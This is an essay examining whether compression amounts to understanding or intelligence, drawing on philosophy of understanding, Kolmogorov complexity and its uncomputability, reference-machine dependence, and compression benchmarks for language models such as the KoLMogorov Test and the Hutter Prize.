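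This reply protects the link between compression and understanding but makes it almost impossible to refute, because if sensitivity to any regularity counts as understanding something, then every working compressor understands something. Under their own definition, the zip program would also need a mental model, and it is doubtful that a record of recent strings and symbol frequencies is one.

Queloz and Beckmann also reject the idea that structure in the world is always deep and structure in our notation always shallow. The discovery that one logical connective can replace all the others is about notation, yet it advanced our understanding of logic. A system that has captured English grammar has also found something much deeper than which words tend to follow which, even if it has learned nothing about the world.

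### Single causes, people and episodes

The opposite test is to look for understanding where there is little to compress. One possible example is Wilkenfeld's daughter, who knows that he is late because a meeting ran long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we typically understand even an isolated event, such as a cup of coffee spilling, by connecting it with another, such as a knee jostling the table.

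We can count the bits that such a connection saves. Suppose a knee jostles the table on one morning in 500, and the cup spills on half of those mornings and never otherwise. A spill has a probability of 1/1,000, so an ideal code uses about 10 bits to record it. A jostle takes 9 bits, and a spill given a jostle takes 1. Someone who knows the connection can therefore record both events in 10 bits, while someone who treats them as unrelated needs 19. But stating the connection would take more than 9 bits, so it shortens the full record only if there are many spills. If we want to record only the spill, mentioning the jostle saves nothing. The same is true of any cause and effect, because the two together are never more probable than the effect alone. For a one-off event, learning the cause moves the surprise from the effect to the cause without reducing the total.

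Yet we do understand the spill better once we know about the knee. A compressionist's best reply is that our understanding comes from general knowledge about tables and cups, which compresses a great many events, and that learning the cause lets us identify which part of that knowledge applies. I see nothing in the arithmetic that contradicts this reply, but it changes the compressionist's claim.

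 What gets compressed is now a whole class of events, and the understanding of this one spill depends on compression done elsewhere.

Understanding particular people raises a different problem. Wilkenfeld observes that he could reconstruct far more of an unopened letter from a romantic partner than of one from a stranger, because he understands how his partner thinks. That fits the compression view well. But Morales reports in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves* that Stephen Grimm thinks understanding people takes more than a grasp of structure, and also involves taking something to be good. A casino analyst might predict a gambler's bets almost perfectly but see no appeal in gambling, while the gambler's sister predicts them badly but has felt the same pull. If she understands something about him that the analyst misses, the code length of his bets does not measure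 it. A compressionist can say that she is better at generating a different kind of information, such as what a win feels like to him. Who understands him better then depends largely on which information counts.

Queloz and Beckmann expect only modest compression in the study of history, because events are often unique and depend on accidents. They call the result schematic understanding. Historians have no laws like Newton's, but they have templates for how wars begin or empires fall, and they use them to consider what would have happened if Archduke Ferdinand had survived. The templates compress history, but accidents can matter just as much and do not compress. If an army lost a battle because of one misread map, a historian who learns about the map understands the defeat better but has one more fact to store.

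The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* discusses Jonathan Kvanvig's example of a reader who learns from a book how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America. Kvanvig thinks she understands this history if she grasps how the facts fit together, even if her beliefs are true only by luck. Duncan Pritchard thinks she does not understand it if the book merely repeats rumours that happen to be correct. A reader of that book and a reader of a reliable one could have the same beliefs, organised in the same way, so descriptions of their beliefs would be equally long. If Pritchard is right, understanding depends partly on where the beliefs came from, and description length cannot measure that.

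### Dellsén's dependency models

Dellsén argues in *Beyond Explanation* that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations around it. Causation is the most familiar kind of dependence, but there may be other kinds, such as the dependence of a theorem on an axiom. The model also covers which things do not depend on which others. The degree of understanding is proportional to the model's accuracy and comprehensiveness, and does not depend on its length.

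Dellsén aims the account at philosophers who think that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation of it, but the examples are also a good test for compression. Galileo argued that heavier bodies do not fall faster than light ones by imagining a light body tied to a heavy one. If heavier bodies did fall faster, the light body should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than either body alone because it is heavier. This example fits the compression view, since a formula for falling bodies is shorter if it leaves out mass.

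The sun and the moon are a harder case. They look almost the same size because the sun is about 400 times wider and 400 times farther away. Generations of astronomers suspected a connection, and on Dellsén's account we understand a little more when we learn that there is none. Yet a code could still save bits by recording one apparent size and writing "same" for the other. The compressionist can reply that this saves only a few bits, fewer than it would take to state a law, and that a law matching the apparent sizes of moons to that of the sun would fail for the moons of other planets.

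Brute facts, which have no explanation, are even harder for compressionists to account for. The fine-structure constant, about 1/137, describes the strength of electromagnetic forces, and physicists can find its value only by measurement. Dellsén argues that if nothing explains this value, a scientist who discovered that would understand electromagnetism better than one who was still unsure. But both scientists have to store the same digits, and they make the same predictions. A mistake about whether the constant has an explanation need not add any bits, whereas a mistake about probabilities can. If an electron goes left or right with equal probability, someone who wrongly gives left a 90% chance will need an average of 1.74 bits per electron to record its direction, instead of 1. A compressionist could reply that discovering that the constant has no explanation adds knowledge but not understanding.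 Dellsén admits that defenders of explanation could say the same.

Dependence also has a direction, and code length on its own does not. For ideal codes based on the same probabilities,

L(A) + L(B|A) = L(B) + L(A|B),

so describing the flagpole first and then its shadow takes exactly as many bits as the reverse. The compressionist's best answer is to widen the data to include what happens when things change. Raising the pole lengthens the shadow, but the shadow also lengthens towards evening and the pole does not grow. A model with the right direction of dependence will describe a record of such changes in fewer bits.

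### Hills's abilities

Alison Hills treats understanding why something is true as a set of abilities, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six from her 2009 account. Someone who understands why p is true, where q is the reason, can follow another person's explanation of p and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion p from q, and can supply q when given p. She can also do both in a similar case, with a new fact and a new reason. For example, a person who understands why a frozen pipe burst can work out that a full bottle will crack in the freezer, and will suspect frost when she finds a cracked one. Hills allows that the abilities come in degrees, but someone who entirely lacks any one of them does not understand why p. Knowing more facts does not make up for a missing ability, because a person could know them and still lack the judgement to apply them.

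Wilkenfeld replies that constructing an explanation is the sort of thing people do when they unpack a compressed representation. The abilities that concern new cases support his reply, since a memorised answer does not help with a question nobody anticipated. The ability to explain in one's own words fits less well. A chess grandmaster may judge a position correctly without being able to say why, and Aristotle's person of practical wisdom acts well without applying explicit rules. Queloz and Beckmann count both as having tacit models, and they treat the carrying over of such skill to new situations as evidence of compression. They also broaden "prediction" to cover anticipating what a situation calls for. This makes their account more inclusive, but it is unclear what data one would encode to test it.

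An AI system that predicts accurately but cannot explain anything has opaque understanding according to Queloz and Beckmann, but by Hills's standard it does not understand why its predictions are true. Queloz and Beckmann say that explanations are good evidence of a mental model because it is difficult, at least for humans, to explain things consistently without one. This may not be as difficult for a machine trained on human explanations, so its fluent explanations may be weaker evidence.

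Christoph Kelp's objection to ability-based accounts of understanding also bears on compression. He imagines an omniscient agent who knows every fact, including which facts follow from which, but never draws an inference. If this agent understands everything, then understanding does not require using a short rule to generate the rest of the facts. A defender of ability-based accounts can deny that the agent understands. Wilkenfeld extends his point about good memories to God, who could have the compressed form as well. Still, an agent with unlimited memory does not need the compressed form, which suggests that agents need compression because they are limited.

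### Identity, sufficiency, necessity and correlation

Compression and understanding are different, because two codes can shorten the same catalogue by the same amount even when only one of them represents anything about planets.

If a code chosen in advance shortens the data by many bits, it almost certainly uses a real regularity in them. Finding such a regularity is weaker than understanding the subject, since the regularity may belong instead to the language of the record or to the habits of the person who wrote it down.

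Understanding requires compression in anyone with a limited memory who can keep answering new questions about an open-ended subject. Compression is not necessary for every gain in understanding, if learning what caused a single spill, or that a constant has no deeper explanation, counts as one. It is also not necessary for understanding a finite subject that a person could memorise whole, unless we have already decided that memorising is not understanding.

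The best-supported claim is a correlation. Of two representations of the same subject, the one with the shorter total length, counting both the rule and its exceptions, is more likely to have captured how the subject works. This holds when there is enough data for a good rule to save more length than it adds, and when the data include new cases and the results of deliberate changes. A regularity in the notation can still give a misleading result, so it helps to repeat the comparison after rewriting the data in another notation. The stenographer would then lose the old abbreviations, but Kepler's laws would be as useful as before.

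## Kolmogorov complexity and why it cannot be measured

Nobody would need to repeat a comparison in one notation after another if a single measure allowed for all of them at once. Kolmogorov complexity comes closest to being that measure. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s. It starts from a universal computer U, a machine that can imitate any other computer if it receives the right instructions first. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop:

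K_U(x) = min{ℓ(p) : U(p) = x}.

A file compressor exploits a few kinds of regularity, but a program can exploit any regularity that a computer can use. The first million decimal digits of pi show no obvious statistical pattern, and listing them takes about 3.3 million bits, yet a program of a few hundred characters can calculate them. K is also never much larger than the length of the best two-part code. If a computer can calculate a probability distribution P, then K(x) is at most −log₂ P(x) + K(P), plus a constant. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, uses the name "Kolmogorov's Thesis" for the claim that the definition of K captures the intuitive idea of a shortest effective code.

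K is an odd measure of how much there is to understand, because a million coin tosses have a complexity of about a million bits even though there is nothing in them to understand. Measures such as sophistication and epiplexity try to count only the structured part of a description. A more basic problem is that no program can calculate K.

### The proof that no program computes K

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so some strings have a complexity above n. Suppose a routine could compute K(x) for every string x. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity is above n.

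This program consists of the routine, a search loop and the number n. Suppose the routine and the loop take 100,000 bits. Writing n takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for n = 1,000,000, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. So a program of little more than 100,000 bits prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the routine cannot exist. A longer routine leads to the same contradiction for a large enough n, because n grows much faster than log₂ n.

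The argument is a version of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that no phrase of fewer than twenty words can name". That phrase has only thirteen words, yet it seems to name the number. In English we can blame the contradiction on the vagueness of "name", but what it means for a program to print a string is precise, so the same reasoning can be used to prove a theorem.

If we try to find K(x) by running programs one at a time, shortest first, until one prints x, we may get stuck on a program that never stops, and no general method can identify all such programs. We could instead run all the programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. That length never increases and eventually reaches K(x), but we have no general way of knowing when it has.

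Chaitin showed that proofs have a similar limit. If everything a formal system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, proves about program lengths is true, then there is some number L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. If it could, a program could search through all proofs in order, stop at the first one of this form and print the string it is about. If the axioms and a proof checker take 100,000 bits, this program would again be far shorter than L for a large enough L, which contradicts the proof. Yet nearly all strings of a million bits have a complexity close to a million. If we toss a coin a million times, we can be almost certain that no short program prints the result, but we cannot prove it.

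The evidence about K(x) is therefore one-sided. Anyone who finds a program that outputs x has shown that K(x) is no greater than the program's length, and a compressed file together with its decompressor counts as such a program. But no compressor can show that K(x) is large, because failing to find a short description doesn't show that none exists. File compressors miss the pattern in the digits of pi, even though a short program can generate them. Likewise, Brahe's catalogue was just as compressible before Kepler as after him.

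### How far the choice of machine matters

The definition also depends on U, the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter. If a 10,000-bit interpreter lets U imitate V, then putting it in front of any program for V gives a program for U. V can imitate U in the same way, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Since c does not depend on x, it hardly matters for long strings. An interpreter of 10,000 bits is 0.01% of the length of a hundred-million-bit file.

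But the theorem does not limit the size of c. Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, its complexity on an ordinary machine is almost certainly around a million bits. A second machine could print s when its input is 0 and, when its input starts with 1, run the rest of the input as the ordinary machine would. This machine is also universal, and on it the complexity of s is one bit.

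Less contrived machines can also disagree about which of two explanations is shorter. Suppose a lamp is on or off in each of 100 seconds, and that it is on exactly when the number of the second is prime. One explanation is the rule for primes. Another is that the lamp is on when the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, with exceptions at 1, 2, 3, 5, 49, 77 and 91. In the notation used earlier for the modulo-113 table, a plain machine needs 32 characters for the first rule:

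`n>1 and all(n%d for d in 2..n-1)`

The divisibility rule turns the lamp on when `(n%2)*(n%3)*(n%5)` is not zero. The expression has 17 characters, and each exception to the rule takes about 7 bits. On a second machine with a built-in test for primes, the first rule shrinks to `prime(n)`.

| Explanation | Plain machine, 100 seconds | Machine with prime test, 100 seconds | Plain machine, 1,000 seconds | Machine with prime test, 1,000 seconds |
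|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 256 bits | 64 bits | 256 bits | 64 bits |
| Not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, plus exceptions | about 190 bits | about 190 bits | about 1,180 bits | about 1,180 bits |

After 100 seconds, the wrong explanation has the shorter description on the plain machine. After about 200 seconds, the two explanations are nearly equal in length, and after 1,000 seconds, the divisibility rule has 104 exceptions and the longer description on both machines.

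Wilkenfeld says the choice of language does not matter much as long as the language is expressive enough and the data rich enough. This holds for the lamp at 1,000 seconds but not at 100. How rich the data must be depends on c, because a ranking is guaranteed to stay the same on a different machine only when one explanation is shorter than the other by more than 2c. A complete interpreter can easily take thousands of bits, so c can be large.

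Many of Wilkenfeld's examples are not rich in this sense, since they concern one proof or one late arrival, so the choice of language can decide who counts as understanding better. For example, a language with induction built in would favour the logician over the student who memorised the proof, much as the prime test favours the rule for primes.

### The search for a natural machine

Most people would say that Müller's second machine is rigged, and that s really has a complexity of a million bits. To justify this, we need a reason to prefer one universal machine to another. Müller tried to find one by comparing how hard machines are to imitate. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, whereas the ordinary machine needs the whole of s to imitate the rigged one. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, we could feed machines random bits so that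 they imitate one another at random. The share of time each machine is imitated in the long run would then measure how natural it is.

Müller proved that no such long-run shares exist for the set of all universal machines. There is an endless series of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that approaches 1 along the series, so the process can keep moving along it and never return. The method does work for some smaller sets of machines, but the choice of set is arbitrary. If we relabel the outputs of all the machines in a working set in the same way, the new set works equally well.

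This relabelling matters when we measure the complexity of a physical system. To give a complexity to the state of a box of gas, we have to write that state as a string, and we could list the molecules' positions before their velocities or the other way round. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity and so must fail. The argument is convincing against purely mathematical solutions, but it does not rule out choosing a machine for another reason, such as its short names for the quantities physicists measure.

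Philosophers had already found the same problem in accounts of laws of nature. David Lewis held that the laws are the axioms of the system that best combines simplicity with strength. But a system's simplicity depends on its vocabulary, a point that *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws* (2016) traces to Lewis and David Armstrong, both writing in 1983. Lewis imagined a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where a given theory is true and to nothing in other worlds. The theory then shrinks to "everything is F", much as s shrinks to a single bit. Lewis therefore admitted only predicates for perfectly natural properties, which raises the question of how we know which properties are perfectly natural.

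Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, are more optimistic. One way to estimate the complexity of short strings is to run huge numbers of small programs and count how often they output each string. They report that such estimates generally converge, and so may not depend much on the machine as long as it is "natural". This is useful in practice, but without a definition of "natural", the convergence may show only that researchers tend to pick similar machines.

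A bad reference machine does limited harm when the task is only to predict. Solomonoff's method, which gives shorter programs more weight, makes at most a fixed number of extra errors on any sequence that a program generates. Agents that act have no such guarantee. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed this for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that weights all computable environments by their simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

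Leike and Hutter chose a machine on which one particular environment has a very short description. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. AIXI then keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets every third one right, AIXI will keep being right a third of the time, although guessing at random would do better. It never learns that departing from the policy would not end its rewards, because it never departs. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, some machine weights environments so that the policy counts as almost perfectly intelligent.

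One might accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from a standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Their bounds suggest that this rule would also accept some bad machines. If AIXI deviates from the bad machine's policy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the bad machine can imitate the good one with an extra 10 bits. For the good machine to imitate the bad one, the interpreter mainly has to describe the good machine and the policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy.

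### Measures that a computer can calculate

Statisticians who use MDL avoid uncomputability by fixing a class of models, and a code for each, before they see the data. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary compression as looking for a good model within a particular class, whereas Kolmogorov complexity takes the class of all computable functions. If the class is small enough, a computer can often find the shortest description, but any regularity outside the class counts as noise. For example, the digits of pi count as random if the class contains only codes based on digit frequencies. The choice of class is also about as arbitrary as the choice of machine, but it is explicit, and anyone who objects can repeat the calculation with another class.

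Leonid Levin kept all programs but charged for their running time. If a program p takes τ(p) steps, then

Kt(x) = min{ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)},

where the minimum is over programs that print x. Doubling the running time costs only one bit. If the 296-bit program for the modulo-113 table runs for about 260,000 steps, for example, its total is 314 bits. Kt is computable because there is always at least one program to compare with, the one that simply contains x and prints it. If that program costs B bits, we can ignore every program longer than B bits and stop every other program after 2^B steps.

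Levin's Kt measures how long a rule is, as K does, and also how hard the rule is to find by blind search. A search that shares its time among all programs, giving more to the shorter ones, will find p after roughly 2^ℓ(p) × τ(p) steps, and the logarithm of this number is the value Kt assigns to p. The search is hopeless in practice, since a 296-bit program would take more than 10^89 steps to find. Kt also depends on the choice of machine, because a built-in routine shortens programs, as it did for the lamp.

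### Asking language models for the program

People find rules without blind search, and language models might be able to as well. Yoran and colleagues created the KoLMogorov Test to measure how well they do, by giving a model a sequence of numbers for which it has to write the shortest Python program that prints it. In one example, a sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits, contains runs such as 110, 113, 116 among arbitrary numbers. The standard compressor gzip cannot shorten it. Encoding it with a language model's predictions takes 416 bits, and a program that builds it from its parts takes 320 bits.

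The test uses recorded speech in three formats, text from Wikipedia, and human DNA, mostly cut into sequences of 128 bytes. It also uses synthetic sequences made by random programs in a small language that Yoran and colleagues designed. They compressed each model's programs and the data with gzip, then divided the length of the compressed programs by that of the compressed data, so a ratio above 1 means that the programs were longer.

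| Data | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, length ratio | Llama-3.1-405B, correct programs | Llama-3.1-405B, length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 69.5% | 1.34 | 35.6% | 1.66 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 36.4% | 1.43 | 15.0% | 1.66 |
| Speech, main features only | 83.8% | 1.33 | 29.6% | 1.58 |
| DNA | 50.3% | 1.73 | 24.8% | 2.06 |
| Text | 54.2% | 1.94 | 6.5% | 3.17 |
| Synthetic | 44.7% | 1.65 | 33.3% | 2.18 |

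Even the correct programs were longer than the gzipped data on average, partly because gzip is not designed for Python. Yoran and colleagues inspected a sample of the correct programs for natural data and found that over 95% just repeated the input in some way, compared with only 20% for synthetic data. So a high score on natural data mostly means that a model copied the input accurately. Most errors came from misusing an operation, such as repeating a number the wrong number of times.

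Nobody knows the Kolmogorov complexity of the natural sequences, so a model's failure to shorten one does not prove that it missed a pattern. Sometimes, though, we know there was a pattern because another compressor shortened the sequences. Gzip shortened 8-bit speech sequences of 128 bytes to 62% of their length, while in the same comparison Llama wrote a correct program for only 14% of them.

Yoran and colleagues also trained their own model, SeqCoder-8B, on a million synthetic sequences and the programs that generated them. It wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new synthetic sequences, with a length ratio of 0.56, but for at most 0.1% of natural sequences. They encoded its programs with a code made for their small language, which had every routine the synthetic data needed. This is the same advantage that the prime test gave the second machine, and it disappeared on natural data.

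The rules of the public leaderboard, *The KoLMogorov-Test*, similarly treat Python and its standard library as free but count a contestant's decoder towards the total. When reporting results, contestants may treat additional code as negligible if it stays under 100 kilobytes, a tenth of the size of the one-megabyte data sets, and does not grow with the sequence. In June 2026 the leaderboard still listed no models newer than those in the original paper, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024. Models now write far better code, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

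SuperARC, a 2025 test by Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues, also rests on the idea that compression is comprehension. It gives models sequences of increasing algorithmic complexity, mostly binary, and asks for the pattern behind each. According to Hernández-Orallo's summary of the main result in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), language models mostly answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence". This fits what Yoran and colleagues saw on natural data. But for a short binary string, printing the sequence may be the right answer, because any cleverer program could be longer than the string.

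Hernández-Orallo also objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of sequences, does not exclude those with more than one reasonable continuation, and treats a model's cultural knowledge as contamination. He is not a neutral critic, since he helped create a rival test, the C-test, in 1998. And leaving out cultural knowledge makes sense if we want to know whether a model can find a rule it has never seen.

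Zenil and colleagues have since tested prediction rather than program writing. They had 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predict streams of digits produced by a known set of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with a simple code that learns each digit's frequency as it goes. A predictor that mixes many programs and gives this code a tenth of the initial weight can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the simple code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. The models lost bits by assigning probability to continuations that none of the programs produces.

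Zenil and colleagues conclude that language models do not approximate Solomonoff's method. The evidence is strong for most of the models they tested, which fell further and further behind over 256 digits. It is weaker for the three best, whose deficit settled at 7 to 13 bits. A mixture that initially gave the simple code less weight would show the same pattern.

### A language model as the reference machine

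Hernández-Orallo's new version of the C-test uses a language model as the machine that runs the programs, which are prompts in ordinary language. Each program is scored by adding the number of bits needed to encode the prompt under the model's probabilities to the logarithm of the number of tokens the model processes while carrying it out. A short program for continuing "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". On a traditional machine, which has no built-in geographical information, the program would have to contain the list.

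The test includes a sequence only if all programs of nearly minimal complexity continue it the same way. It excludes a, b, b, c, c, for example, because the next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, but d if every letter after a appears twice. "Nearly minimal" means that a program's complexity is above the minimum by no more than the complexity of the simplest exception clause, so a rival answer can't qualify just by adding "except for the next letter" to the best program. The best program must therefore also be shorter than a plain list of the letters by at least this margin.

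Using a reference model with 14 billion parameters, Hernández-Orallo found that twelve language models did worse on sequences with a higher Kt (rank correlation −0.79). The models' scores also had a correlation of 0.76 with an index that combines many other benchmarks. Part of this agreement is expected because the reference model and the tested models were trained on similar kinds of text, so sequences that are easy to describe with the reference model are likely to resemble what the tested models were trained on.

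*The Value of a Prompt* (2026) defines complexity relative to a language model in another way. A program is a string of bits that fixes the model's random choices as it generates text, and the complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that makes the model produce it. The value of a prompt is the number of bits by which it shortens that program. This complexity is easy to compute, but it is always within two bits of −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the text. It is therefore essentially the text's code length under a single fixed model, and it does not reflect patterns that the model fails to capture.

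A language model is a less arbitrary choice of reference machine when we want to measure what people, or models trained on their writing, would find simple. The list of kings and queens of England is simple on such a machine because a few common words are enough to retrieve it. On a model trained only on records of chess games, the shortest program would probably have to spell out every name.

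## The argument that better compression is greater intelligence

Solomonoff wanted a general method of prediction, not a measure of complexity. He used program length to weight each hypothesis before any data arrive. The argument that better compressors are more intelligent starts from his method. Mathematicians have proved the early steps, but no theorem supports the last one.

### From program lengths to an ideal agent

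Solomonoff's method gives every program p a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), so each extra bit of length halves the weight. The weight of a string x is the sum over all programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). A program drops out of the sum as soon as its output disagrees with the data, and the shortest remaining programs have the most influence.

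Suppose the data x come from a process μ, which may be random, and the shortest program for calculating its probabilities has K(μ) bits. Then M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the true probability of x, apart from a constant factor that depends on the reference machine. Taking logarithms, we find that encoding the data with M takes at most about K(μ) bits more than encoding them with the true probabilities, however long the data are. On a machine that runs the invented language used for the modulo-113 table, encoding all 12,769 entries with M would take only about 300 bits.

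The predictions also converge to the true probabilities. Over an endless sequence of bits, the expected sum of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities is at most about 0.35 × K(μ). For a process μ whose shortest description is 300 bits, that bound is 104, so on average no more than 10,400 predictions can be off by more than 0.1. These theorems apply to a predictor that no computer can run.

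Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action with AIXI, which weights environments as Solomonoff weights programs. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring the intelligence of any policy π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that π can expect in μ. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but this is nearly true by definition, because AIXI maximises the same weighted average. The score also depends on the reference machine, which can be as badly chosen as Leike and Hutter's.

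*Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) overstates Hutter's result by describing it as a proof that finding a rational agent's best behaviour is equivalent to compressing its observations. AIXI uses every program that fits its observations, not just the shortest, and it still has to plan using its predictions. Planning can be hard even when the rules are short and fully known. The rules of chess fit on a page, but two players who know them perfectly can differ enormously in strength. AIXI avoids this problem only because it has unlimited computing time.

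The last step of the argument is to infer that a better practical compressor is a more intelligent practical system, since ideal compression gives ideal prediction and ideal prediction allows ideal action. This does not follow, because a theorem about the best possible compressor does not establish how weaker ones rank in intelligence, and a program can save bits on one kind of data without improving at anything else.

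Even the link between compression and prediction is weaker for real computers than for ideal ones. Pass (2026) proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that one can turn any next-token predictor into an order-preserving compressor, and any such compressor into a predictor, with a difference in error of at most 2. A compressor preserves order if its compressed files sort in the same order as the originals. Most cryptographers believe that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. If they do exist, other compressors may not yield an equally good predictor.

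For example, suppose each line of a file gives the product of two random 1,024-bit primes, followed by the primes themselves. A compressor can store only the primes, in about 2,000 bits, and multiply them to recover the product. A program that predicts the line from left to right needs about 2,000 bits for the product and then hundreds more for the first prime, because it has no practical way to factorise the product.

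### The Hutter Prize

Hutter has offered money for better text compression since 2006. The contest's official page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, calls intelligence a slippery concept and file sizes hard numbers. Contestants compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia, without losing any of it. The Hutter Prize rules allow 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours on an ordinary processor, without graphics chips. An entry must improve on the record by at least 1%.

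The size of the programs counts towards the total, so a contestant gains nothing by hiding a copy of the file in the decompressor. The score is therefore close to L(H) + L(D|H).

Mahoney chose text because of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Let P(s) be the probability that people would write the string s. A machine that could calculate P for every string could answer a question q by choosing each possible answer a with probability P(qa)/P(q). If the judge and the human contestant both use P, the machine's answers will be indistinguishable from the human's.

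Mahoney answers the objection that people can hold a conversation but cannot compress text efficiently. He says they are good at the difficult part, which is knowing that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod", but they cannot calculate exactly the same probabilities twice, as a compressor and decompressor must.

He also considers a lossy contest, in which programs would only have to preserve the ideas in the text. This would need human judges, and discarding the exact wording would save little space. If a sentence has 1,000 equally good phrasings, recording which one the writer chose takes only about ten bits.

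Mahoney's argument is about ideal compression of everything people might say. His earlier *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) argued that this is a harder problem than passing Turing's test, so a machine could pass the test without compressing perfectly. We also can't infer from his argument how much conversational ability to expect from a program that makes an encyclopedia 1% smaller.

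The latest award listed on the prize's page went to Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024, for a total of 110,793,128 bytes. That is 5% below the 2019 record of 116,673,681 bytes. In those five years, language models went from writing rambling paragraphs to passing professional exams. James Bowery, who organises the prize with Hutter and Mahoney, reported in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* in August 2026 that the rate of entries had increased thirtyfold, so a new record may be close.

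Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* is a separate ranking for the same file, open to programs that need more computing power. The program nncp led it in March 2026 with 107,261,318 bytes. In September, Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) took second place with 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per character.

In 2006 Mahoney estimated that written English contains about 1 bit of information per character, or 1.25 with capitals and punctuation. He believed that a program that compressed the file as well as a person could predict it would have solved language modeling. The best programs now use fewer bits per character than he estimated, but the file contains markup that is easier to predict than prose, so they may still predict the prose worse than people do.

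A stronger objection is that the prize ranks current AI systems in the wrong order. Using a language model that takes up hundreds of gigabytes would score worse than leaving the one-gigabyte file uncompressed. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte needs about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. The essay proposes testing programs on future edits to Wikipedia instead, which they could not have stored in advance, and limiting their computing power but not counting their size. But such a contest would measure only predictive compression, and a huge collection of special cases could beat a short set of rules.

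### Theories, curiosity and the detective story

Chaitin's claim that comprehension is compression does not assume an ideal agent. In his account, a scientific theory is a program that calculates the observations, and it explains them only if it is shorter than they are. This is a standard for judging theories, but it does not specify how a learner should search for them.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that curiosity works by rewarding compression progress. A curious learner is rewarded for each bit it saves by finding a better way to encode what it has already observed. A learner that had stored the modulo-113 table as a plain list would save about 43,000 bits by noticing that a + b equals b + a, and about as many again by finding the full rule. After that it would get no further reward from the table, and it would never get any from a list of coin tosses, so it would lose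 interest both in what it already understands and in pure noise.

Programmers can build this motive into an artificial agent. It only partly explains human curiosity, since people also want to know who won a match, even though the result rarely helps them compress anything they have seen before.

Sutskever claims that a model must pick up relations in the world to predict text sufficiently well. He supports this with the example of a detective story, which Queloz and Beckmann retell. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict the name accurately, a model has to infer which characters lied, what they wanted and what actually happened, rather than just rely on the murderer often being the butler.

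Sutskever's example is persuasive about the murderer's name, but a model's score depends on the whole book. Suppose there are eight equally likely suspects, so that solving the case saves 3 bits. At 1 bit per character, a novel of 500,000 characters takes 500,000 bits. Knowing the murderer would also make the detective's explanation easier to predict, which might save a few hundred more bits, but the total saving would be less than 0.1%. A model that rarely solves the murder could therefore have nearly the same average log loss as one that always does. Sutskever's argument is strongest for a model that predicts almost perfectly, because only the difficult bits are left to save.

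### Block's table of conversations

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test without any intelligence of its own. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next line. Block held that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

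The table needs an answer for everything the judge might type. At 1 bit per character, there are roughly 2^n likely messages of n characters, so each extra character doubles the number of entries. A judge who types 1,000 words in an hour produces about 6,000 characters, which gives 2^6,000, or about 10^1,806, possibilities. After only about 270 characters, or 45 words, the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80). People can hold the same conversation with far less storage. Mahoney cites Thomas Landauer's estimate that human long-term memory holds about 10^9 bits.

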